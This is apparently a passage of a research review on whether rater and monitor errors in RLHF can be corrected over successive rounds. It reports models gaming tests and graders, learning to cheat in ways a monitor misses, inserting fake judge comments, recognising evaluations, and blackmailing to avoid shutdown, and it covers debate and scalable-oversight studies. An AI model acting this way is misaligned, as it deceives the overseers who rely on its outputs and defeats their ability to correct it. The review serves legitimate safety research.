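Turner's objection may therefore be weaker for this kind of training than for RLHF on single replies. But no study described here shows a model that has learned to seek high human ratings and gets them by exploiting raters' errors. The evidence for reward-seeking comes mostly from studies that use automated graders of code, and the models in the evidence that people are fooled mostly show no sign of it.

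Experiments on automated evaluators also show that exploitation can spread beyond the task where a model learned it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit flaws in their training environments, sometimes while their ordinary task scores stayed level or improved. The strategies transferred to other tasks to a limited extent, and other models learned them by imitation. Researchers at Anthropic report in *training a misaligned reward seeker* that a large model trained on many exploitable tasks became willing to take harmful actions for reward. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* cites a reproduction of related Anthropic work. Open models in that reproduction consistently learned to exploit their tests, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs.

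An evaluator's mistakes can also determine which kind of cheating a model learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes experiments on models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, trained with a flawed reward and an automated monitor that checked for cheating. The monitor systematically missed some kinds of cheating. When training penalised everything the monitor flagged, the models learned to cheat in ways it did not detect. Removing the flagged examples from training did not prevent cheating either.

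Penalizing outputs that a monitor flags as cheating changes which outputs score highest. Suppose an honest solution earns 5 points, and two ways of cheating earn 8 each. If the monitor flags only the first way, a 10-point penalty lowers its score to −2, while the second still earns 8. Training then moves towards the second, and the number of flagged outputs falls, so a developer who counts flags would conclude that the model had become more honest.

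Cloud's alternative keeps the monitor's flags out of the reward. Training on flagged examples changes only a separate set of added parameters, which the developer removes at the end. Training therefore gives the model no incentive to avoid the monitor, because being flagged does not lower the reward. Removing the added parameters reduced or stopped the cheating while keeping improvements on the intended task. The monitor was a program and the tasks were chosen to be exploitable, but the monitor missed the same kind of output every time, which is the property that matters in item 20.

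## Whether errors can be found and corrected over successive rounds

OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o only a few days after releasing it. Cases like this are the obvious objection to premise 4, that developers will not remove raters' errors in time. Developers train a model, see how it fails, change the ratings or the instructions to raters, and train again. They can do this without a theory of human error, as long as they can notice the next mistake and try again. Today's models are weak enough that developers can still try again after a failure.

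### The case for trial and error

Paul Christiano made the best-known version of this reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), posted later in the same month as Yudkowsky's list. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim, which he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates with this one, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He points out that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, unanswered theoretical questions, and standards for understanding networks' inner workings that they cannot yet meet, all of which give feedback on what works. Yudkowsky grants in item 3 of his list that weaker systems yield information, so the two actually disagree about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

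Christiano expects much of it to apply because developers keep training a model as its intelligence gradually increases, so each set of corrections needs to hold only until the next. He compares this to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the range of behaviour we now see in people. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme at every stage, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities. But the comparison assumes that the breeders can recognise friendliness, and item 20 gives a reason to doubt that raters can.

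Some failures might not appear early. Yudkowsky's example in item 13 is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. Christiano replies that researchers can study such deception in advance. He has put the chance that they can at above 50%, if it turns out to be a problem at all, and is nearly certain that they can study the exploitation of faulty rewards in advance.

He also concedes that people often settle disputes about method only when their failures become impossible to ignore. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so that reality "won't 'force us'" to solve it until it is too late. He also thinks there is probably no reward function that people could physically build and would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to optimise as hard as possible, which is close to premise 3. He hopes instead for a reward function that gets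 smarter in parallel with the AI, so his reply disputes premise 4 but not most of the rest of item 20.

In Zack Davis's LessWrong dialogue about bribing raters, the optimist argues that researchers can study language models now, before later models are powerful enough to kill anyone, and that "the iterative design loop hasn't failed yet". The optimist admits that this cannot last forever, because people will eventually no longer be part of the process. But if developers avoid rewarding the wrong thing early on, the optimist argues, they will have fairly friendly models to help them avoid mistakes with the next generation.

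A commenter on Yudkowsky's list similarly proposed gradually raising an AI's autonomy and the stakes of its work, and using each system to supervise its successor. Yudkowsky asked what such a cautious project could accomplish before a less careful company destroyed the world six months later. The commenter suggested safety research, regulators and monitoring. Premise 4 includes the words "in time", and the time developers have depends partly on their competitors.

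Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also responded to the list. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team gave their views on Yudkowsky's items without attribution. Two commented on item 20:

- One mostly agreed but called the item misleading. A major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model cannot easily exploit whatever systematic errors remain.
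- The other agreed with the literal statement but was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the parts of human feedback that matter most.

Neither disputed that raters err systematically. The team noted a general problem with its exercise: people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk followed from it. They differed on item 13, which is about problems that appear only above some level of intelligence. One expected many problems to appear early and many others late. Another thought researchers could look for examples in weaker systems, and a third mostly disagreed with the item because demonstrations would be available.

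### What training on approval hides

Two months after Christiano's reply, Wentworth published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He accepts that trial and error works well in most technical fields, and that people will probably survive if it works for AI. The dangerous cases are therefore mostly those where it fails. A sudden jump in ability or a deceptive model could cause this, but Wentworth thinks there are simpler causes.

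His main example is a software executive who worries about errors in the company's product. The executive pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. Some developers fix faults, but others find it easier to stop the software from reporting them. Customers then have as much trouble as before, or more, while the dashboard improves. The executive can no longer use the dashboard to find out what to fix.

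Wentworth argues that RLHF does the same thing. Marking down outputs that look wrong fixes some problems, but it also favours outputs whose problems people do not see. He thinks that some errors will remain and that correction makes them harder to find, even with models of modest ability. One of his examples is the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Researchers noticed the trick and changed the scene to prevent it, so the example also supports the view that errors can be found and corrected.

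Wentworth argues that organisations hide problems at every level and that the public often learns of them only after a disaster. One could object that companies have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that we survived these disasters because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone.

In a later exchange with Davis, Wentworth used leaded gasoline to illustrate errors that take years to become apparent. Adding lead to fuel stopped engines from knocking, and drivers could hear the difference at once, but the damage to children's brains took decades to measure. A rater who scores a model's recommendation immediately can't observe slow harms any more than a driver who has just filled the tank can, so a model trained on such ratings learns to ignore them. Correction can also fail after people notice a problem, as it did when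 some doctors warned about lead in the 1920s and companies sold the fuel anyway.

Wentworth lists other errors that ratings could conceal. Raters may reward detailed citations that nobody has time to check, a false belief that they share with the model's developers, or a falsehood that experts believe too. Anyone with access to a library can check a citation, and the developer can hire a specialist to correct a common misconception, but no one is available to correct a mistake that every specialist makes.

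Researchers can also easily run a study that cannot detect the problem. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 70 right. Raters approve all the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so its approval rate is 80%. After another round of training, it gets only 65 right, but its mistakes are more convincing. Raters approve all the correct answers and 28 of the 35 wrong ones, so approval rises to 93% while accuracy falls by 5 points. A new group of raters with the same weaknesses would also see an improvement. This was Wentworth's objection to the summarisation experiment. He argues that researchers must score results by some better standard than the ratings used in training, as the weak-to-strong experiments and Wen and colleagues' study did.

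### A hundred errors over five rounds

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a model can exploit 100 errors in its ratings, developers can notice only 80 of them, and each round of training fixes half of the noticeable errors that remain. Over five rounds, the total falls from 100 to 60, 40, 30, 25 and 22.5. By then only 2.5 noticeable errors are left on average, and the 20 unnoticeable ones make up 89% of the total, up from 20% at the start.

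Christiano and Davis can point out that five rounds removed more than three-quarters of the errors, and that nobody had to understand them all in advance. Wentworth can point out that the developers have fixed nearly all the visible errors and none of the others. If the developers judge the model by the visible errors, they will think it is 97% fixed.

The example leaves out several things that could change the result, and the table shows the position after five rounds under different assumptions.

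| Assumption | Noticeable errors left | Unnoticeable errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| A quarter of the repairs only hide the error | 2.5 | 39.4 | 41.9 |
| Each new model adds 16 noticeable errors and 4 unnoticeable ones | 33.5 | 40 | 73.5 |
| After each round, better tests reveal a quarter of the unnoticeable errors | 6.6 | 4.7 | 11.4 |

The second row represents the case of Wentworth's software executive. The developers see 2.5 errors, as in the original example, although the true total is nearly twice as high. The last row is the most favourable, yet its developers know of more remaining errors than the developers in the first two rows. A low count of known problems is therefore poor evidence of success unless the developers also know how good they are at finding problems.

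Whether new ability creates new errors matters more with every round. In the third row, the noticeable errors eventually settle at 32, because repairs keep up with new arrivals, but the unnoticeable ones increase by 4 each round without limit. Another participant in the discussion with Davis described how this could happen with an AI that writes code. People reward it for code in which they find no security flaws. At first this teaches it to write safer code. Once it understands security better than its reviewers do, it can get full marks for code whose flaws only a more intelligent reviewer would see. The reviewers are no worse than before and the reward is defined in the same way, but it now has an error that the earlier model could not exploit.

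The harm that remains also depends on how harmful the uncorrected errors are. Five rounds of the original process reduce total harm by only 28% if each unnoticeable error is ten times as harmful as a noticeable one, but by 95% if each noticeable error is ten times as harmful as an unnoticeable one. There is some reason to expect the second case, since large harms attract attention. But that attention comes after the harm has happened, which is too late for the errors premise 4 describes. If each unnoticeable error has an independent 1% chance of preventing any further round, the chance that at least one does so is 18% with 20 such errors and 33% with 40.

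Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason to think most of the errors that survive would not be so severe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, he agrees that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But he expects reinforcement learning to use tasks that last a week, or a month at most, and the natural result is a model that cheats to get a high score within that period. Taking over the world makes sense only for a model with much longer-term aims. Shah thinks short-term deception might develop into such aims, but that we should not expect this by default. On his view, many of the errors in the example would lead to bad work, but few to catastrophe.

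### Whether repairs last

The calculation assumes that a repaired error stays repaired. Developers usually train their next model afresh, so the assumption concerns their methods as much as any one model.

The best evidence that errors can be found and corrected over successive rounds comes from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he describes how nervous he had become a year earlier because models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning were behaving badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had the highest rates of deception Anthropic had recorded, though it corrected most of this before release. Many models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down.

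Simple fixes then worked well against harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. Anthropic added some examples of good behaviour, prompts for reinforcement learning and artificial data for the reward model. Leike reports that the rate of harmful behaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and had stayed there. Broader measures of misalignment also improved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and again to Opus 4.5, and models from OpenAI and Google improved at about the same time. These improvements are what the optimists predicted, although the rate had stayed near zero for less than four months.

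Leike's main measure is an automated audit, in which one AI agent tries to provoke the model into bad behaviour and another model judges the results. He calls this very imperfect but the best available. It has the advantage of not depending on the approval of ordinary raters, but it can find only problems that the auditing agent tests for and the judge recognises as bad. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. Without that data, the model recognised tests less often and also behaved better. If its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests, we would expect it to have behaved worse.

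Other failures have been harder to fix. Sonnet 3.7's cheating on tests was well known by early 2025. More than a year later, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes both figures from the companies' own reports. A model can't succeed honestly at an impossible task, so these rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary work, and the newest models cheat less on complex tasks, as Cawley reported. Still, this error was easy to notice and developers had several rounds in which to fix it, so it may be too optimistic to assume that every round halves the noticeable errors.

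Shah told his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that progress is slow partly because a model such as Gemini is a single set of weights that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve one of these, such as safety, has unexpected effects on others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah also thinks that a model's tendency to behave badly could change considerably from one version to the next, because small changes in post-training can have large effects on it. His team therefore tests for some kinds of harmful behaviour before every launch.

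When developers need to act quickly, they often leave the model unchanged. Shah says that most of DeepMind's tools for dealing with problems in a released model are filters outside it, which are much easier to update. A filter protects users from a known kind of bad output, but the model still has whatever tendency produced it. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he argued that AI systems would probably fail in lesser ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction. He said people would presumably learn from the lesser failures and "not just hack around" them. Developers now seem both to learn from failures and to work around them.

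A more recent result suggests that methods of repair can carry over to larger models even if individual repairs do not. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for changes to post-training that would reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, without making the model less capable. The agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced human researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in an audit that used long conversations instead of single questions. If this is typical, developers can reapply a known method at each new size. However, people had already identified all ten failures, so the experiment is evidence about the 80 noticeable errors in the example, not the other 20.

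Boaz Barak of OpenAI sees the same general trend. He writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models are also more aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules for their behaviour, but that the improvement is not enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater ability. Critics objected that companies train against whatever misbehaviour they can observe, so their models would come to look aligned whether or not they were. Neither side had measured the gap between observed and actual alignment. Barak accepted that it exists but thought it was limited, because monitoring and testing are imperfect but not useless.

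### When AI systems do the correcting

Leike does not think present success settles the matter, because he sees current work as alignment "on easy mode", where people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once models take actions that people do not understand, developers would be trying to improve a score on a test they could neither look at nor fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved.

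He plans to avoid that problem by building a model that is as good as people are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. He argues that people would then not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could check the work of this first automated researcher because it would be working in their field at about their level. It would also develop from existing models in small steps, and safeguards could develop with it. By the start of 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts.

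Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that this plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. The plan is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. That estimate depends on judgements with no clear standard of success, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. People make systematic errors in such judgements, and if they train the AIs on their approval, the AIs will learn to produce work that looks right to people.

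Errors then accumulate where reviewers miss them, much as the models in Cloud's experiments learned to cheat in ways their monitor did not detect. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises AI research for approval much more strongly.

They give other reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find:

- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, and so reveal its purpose to the model under test.
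- They can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Methods for aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that no person can follow.
- Copies of one model share the same training and tend to go wrong together.

The last of these can mislead people even when every individual study is sound. Suppose there is initially an even chance that the next model is pursuing hidden goals, and each of ten studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the studies show nothing if it is. The chance is then

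0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

or about fifty times higher. Ten more studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Human science has also made large collective errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing the idea, and a failed test did no harm. An assessment that wrongly clears a dangerous model might not be decisively tested until after the model is released. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that alignment research cannot rely on repeated attempts to correct its errors of judgement. This is premise 4 applied to reviewers of safety research instead of raters.

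Leike anticipated part of this. He admits that his team made little progress on hard tasks without a clear standard, despite working on them for much of 2025. He thinks automated research might not depend much on such tasks, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas. Where models lack judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, they can try many and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. A critical reply to his post points out that repetition by the same model, or by closely related ones, is not an independent check. Such repetition would catch lucky results and coding errors but miss a mistaken view of what the experiment measures. Judgement is also involved in every part of research, including what to plot and which results to mention, so people cannot isolate the doubtful decisions and review only those.

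Shah expects trial and error to work because he thinks many of the underlying difficulties will appear early enough for researchers to work on them. He does not base this on the success of present methods, which he said "isn't really that much evidence" about the problems that worried him in the first place, such as overseeing models whose arguments people struggle to follow. He acknowledges that methods will still have to work when AI systems become powerful enough to take over, and that a system might behave well until then. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, views the evidence similarly but is less hopeful. According to Reed's summary of his June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said that companies' plans might work but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He wants developers to slow down now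 while researchers try a wider range of approaches.

How much developers are willing to do may matter as much as what is possible. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. He expects the risk to depend strongly on how hard people try. Premise 4 could turn out to be true because developers release a model too early, even if a few more rounds of correction would have been enough.

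Researchers could at least measure how many errors reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. If the second team finds 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated detection rate is 80%, which is the number missing from the calculation with 100 errors. The estimate would be too high if the errors that training produces are subtler than the ones an agent plants on request.

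## Whether assisted raters leave fewer errors to exploit

A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors might catch 48 with help from an AI system. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge well alone. One DeepMind researcher relied on it in a reply to item 20. Raters can still make mistakes, as long as the model cannot easily exploit those mistakes.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether assisted raters leave fewer errors to exploit. A model trained on ratings is rewarded for wrong outputs that raters approve, so how often raters are right when the model is wrong matters most. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about a fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) warned that assistance can raise raters' overall accuracy yet make them less accurate than they would be alone when the assistant is wrong. Bridgers called this over-trust.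 *Cognitive Science*, part of the AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists over-trust as an open problem, along with the opposite error of ignoring good advice.

### Critics and debates

An AI critic points out flaws in another model's output, which helps because checking a flaw is usually easier than finding it. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, the rater can run the program on that input. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed another method, debate, in 2018. Two models defend opposite answers before a judge, and training rewards the one the judge believes. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones, because the opponent can win by exposing them.

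Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how many errors a critic catches on programming and logic problems with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it to a weaker judge model, either unopposed or against a critic. In three of five model pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points when the critic took part. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic.

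In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and the judge can't tell whether an objection is right without checking it.

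Nobody trained those models against their judges, so the models had no chance to adapt to them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model on mathematics problems against a weaker AI judge that supplied the reward. Without a critic, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. It soon learned to insert passages written to look like comments from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

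Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, trained at the same time and rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it held up as training continued. This is the best evidence so far that helping the judge can leave a model with fewer errors to exploit.

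But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it left less room to explain subtle mistakes. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

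Debate was more promising with human judges in the experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of a strong model then argued, one for a true statement and one for a false statement. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the two statements, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

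A weighted vote among several human judges did better still, at 65.3%. But individual judges who had read a debate still chose the false statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among AI judges without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The debaters in that study had no training in winning over judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what might happen with such training in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about detective stories, with one side arguing for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across 369 people, this moved verdicts towards the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage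 points, whether or not that side was right.

The margin of error runs from about 3 to 14 points, and none of the four styles had a clear effect alone. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Training would select similarly, however, because it reinforces whichever arguments win.

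### Raters who know the system is usually right

A rater may also trust the system too much before receiving any help. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reported that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts to find out why.

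On a set of factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who asked it nothing did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the figures don't show that questioning the model did harm. A second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, showed no such pattern.

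Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person happens to know the answers to 6 of the other 30. Together they get 76, although the person never found a fault in anything the model wrote. If the next model learns those 6 answers, the advantage disappears, so this kind of oversight works only while people know things the model does not.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer these questions unaided. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, which alone got three of the four right (75%). Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a very short debate. This half scored 73%, and the other half scored 69%. Only the difference between 69% and the model's 75% was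 statistically clear.

The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. This result matters because of item 20, but the researchers had not planned the comparison. These people also moved less towards the model's answers overall, so part of the benefit may have come from general scepticism. Careful questioning sometimes worked. In 72 cases, someone was right although the model had been wrong. In 40 of these, the person had caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from its replies, and in another 20 the model had given the right answer this time.

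The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and told them the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, or 16 hours in all. Half of them also received guiding questions written by GPT-4. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%. Accepting every answer without research would have scored 75%.

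Researching the model's answers also made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Someone who weighed the evidence properly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers. If a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one, a person who starts out 75% confident should rise to 79% after finding no contradiction and drop to zero after finding one. Their confidence in wrong answers would then average about 63%. The participants' comments suggest that many took each supporting detail, or the absence of a contradiction, as strong confirmation.

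Better guidance might have produced a better result, since experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions would help a layperson find the errors. The participants were also laypeople looking for errors in specialised fields, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about stronger methods such as a full debate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar outcome from a test of a new display for reviewing the work of AI agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

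*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same conference, tested AI models on solutions in which experts had marked the errors. Its results are relevant to critics, though they provide no evidence about confirmation bias. Some models could detect that a solution was wrong but could not explain why. One set of tests used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with the argument 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time. If a critic correctly rejects a solution but gives a baseless objection, a rater who checks the objection may well approve the solution.

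### Irving's protocol for a judge who is sometimes wrong

If people keep making systematic errors, the rules of a debate could allow for them, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes one way to do this. In the theory of debate, a large question breaks down into many small ones. People could answer any one of these but not all of them, so the debaters choose which ones to put to a person.

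Irving represents the person as an oracle, H, which takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. Standard theory requires the whole procedure to be safe even with H's systematic errors. Irving considers this demanding and makes the weaker assumption that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. This assumption doesn't require anyone to know which questions H gets wrong.

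One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving gives Bob an extra power:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions.
2. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to H, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If the assumption holds, the questions that people get wrong fit within Bob's allowance. He can mark exactly those and restore the right answers, so a false claim loses just as it would if people never erred. But Bob can also spoil correct answers, so Alice wins only if her argument survives every set of errors he is allowed to introduce.

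Suppose there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 2%, so Bob can overwrite two answers. Alice claims that a drug works. She is right, and people would answer all the relevant questions correctly.

| Alice's argument | Bob's best reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of three answers, all of them needed | Overwrite any one | Bob |
| Two separate chains, either of them enough | Overwrite one answer in each | Bob |
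| Three separate chains, any of them enough | Break two, leaving the third | Alice |
| Three chains that share a question | Overwrite the shared answer | Bob |
| A majority of five answers | Overwrite two, leaving three | Alice |

Having several arguments protects Alice only if they do not all depend on the same point. Three trials of the drug would not help her if all three relied on the same faulty blood test.

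The distribution μ matters as much as ε. Irving points out that μ could describe the questions people normally receive or the questions trained debaters put to them, which could be very different. Suppose people normally face 10,000 equally common questions and get 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. Debaters who have learned what works might take half of their questions from those 100, and people would then be wrong half the time.

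If developers measure ε on the debaters' questions and still set it at 1%, Bob can correct only two of the 100 errors, because each makes up 0.5% of those questions. Many false claims could then win. If developers measure ε on normal questions instead, Bob can correct all 100. But he can use the same allowance against a true claim, so Alice would need 101 separate arguments, or something equally redundant, to be sure of winning. Developers also know which questions their debaters ask, but may not know the distribution of normal questions.

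Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, raised two objections in a comment. In one, he questioned which claims have arguments this robust. He imagined replacing H with an oracle that reports whether any given computer program ever stops, and having Alice claim that one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob could overwrite all of those. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but the last example has the same difficulty, since three or even 50 good arguments would not be enough.

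His other objection was that nobody can measure ε on questions whose true answers are unknown, and those are often the questions for which people want help. Irving replied only to this one, with two suggestions:

- Spend more on some of the questions, for example by giving a team of experts more time, and compare their answers with the ordinary ones. This also requires knowing μ, which Irving admits is hard.
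- Raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing".

The first suggestion amounts to collecting gold labels, so it works only where better answers are available. Under the second, developers choose ε for its usefulness rather than its accuracy. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and useful work stops once ε exceeds 2%, the developers will choose a value near 2% and lose the guarantee.

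Bob's marking rule would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether to reject each question. Developers could sample questions from μ to check that Cliff does not reject too many. But Cliff might have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this. With limited computing power, Bob could mark only errors that have an efficient description. This limit may matter less for the compactly describable errors in item 20, provided that Bob can recognise them.

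*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops a related protocol in which Bob can attack a fragile argument. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob then either shows that small errors in these would overturn her conclusion, or picks one of them to debate further. If a claim depends on 100 parts and people independently judge each part correctly 99% of the time, they will get all of them right only 37% of the time. All earlier theory of debate treats human judgement as a black box. The paper proves that, for any given problem, no protocol that does this can require substantially less work from the debaters than this one. A better protocol would need to use knowledge of how people err, which brings back the problem of modelling those errors.

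### Assistants that share the model's blind spots

A critic's value depends on which errors it catches as well as how many. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which unaided raters would accept 40, and a critic detects 75 of the 100. If its detections are unrelated to what raters notice, it finds 30 of the 40, and raters still accept 10 wrong answers. But a critic that learned from similar raters might find all 60 of the errors they would have caught anyway and only 15 of the 40 they would have missed, so they still accept 25. The critic's detection rate is 75% in both cases, so testing the critic alone would not reveal the difference.

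Bowkis and colleagues note that models trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. A developer who trains both a model and its critic on one set of ratings should therefore expect them to share some errors. They also note that methods such as debate rely on a person being able to judge each small question clearly and correctly. In alignment research, experts still disagree on some of the small questions, so dividing a problem helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

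In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much the errors of people and models overlap. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible deception by AI systems and unsafe plans. The correlation was 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. People therefore tended to catch more of a model's mistakes than another company's model would.

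Help from a model reduced this advantage. One set of raters received up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Another did a series of smaller tasks, most of which Gemini had already filled in. The table shows the accuracy of groups of three raters without help and with help.

| Type of help | All items | Items the model got wrong | Change on items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
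| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller tasks with Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

The second row shows the pattern Bridgers had warned about, in which overall accuracy rose but raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. With Sonnet's help, people were right where the model was wrong on about 7% of all items, down from 12.7%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought Gemini's help was working, but a model trained on the assisted ratings would have had more errors to exploit.

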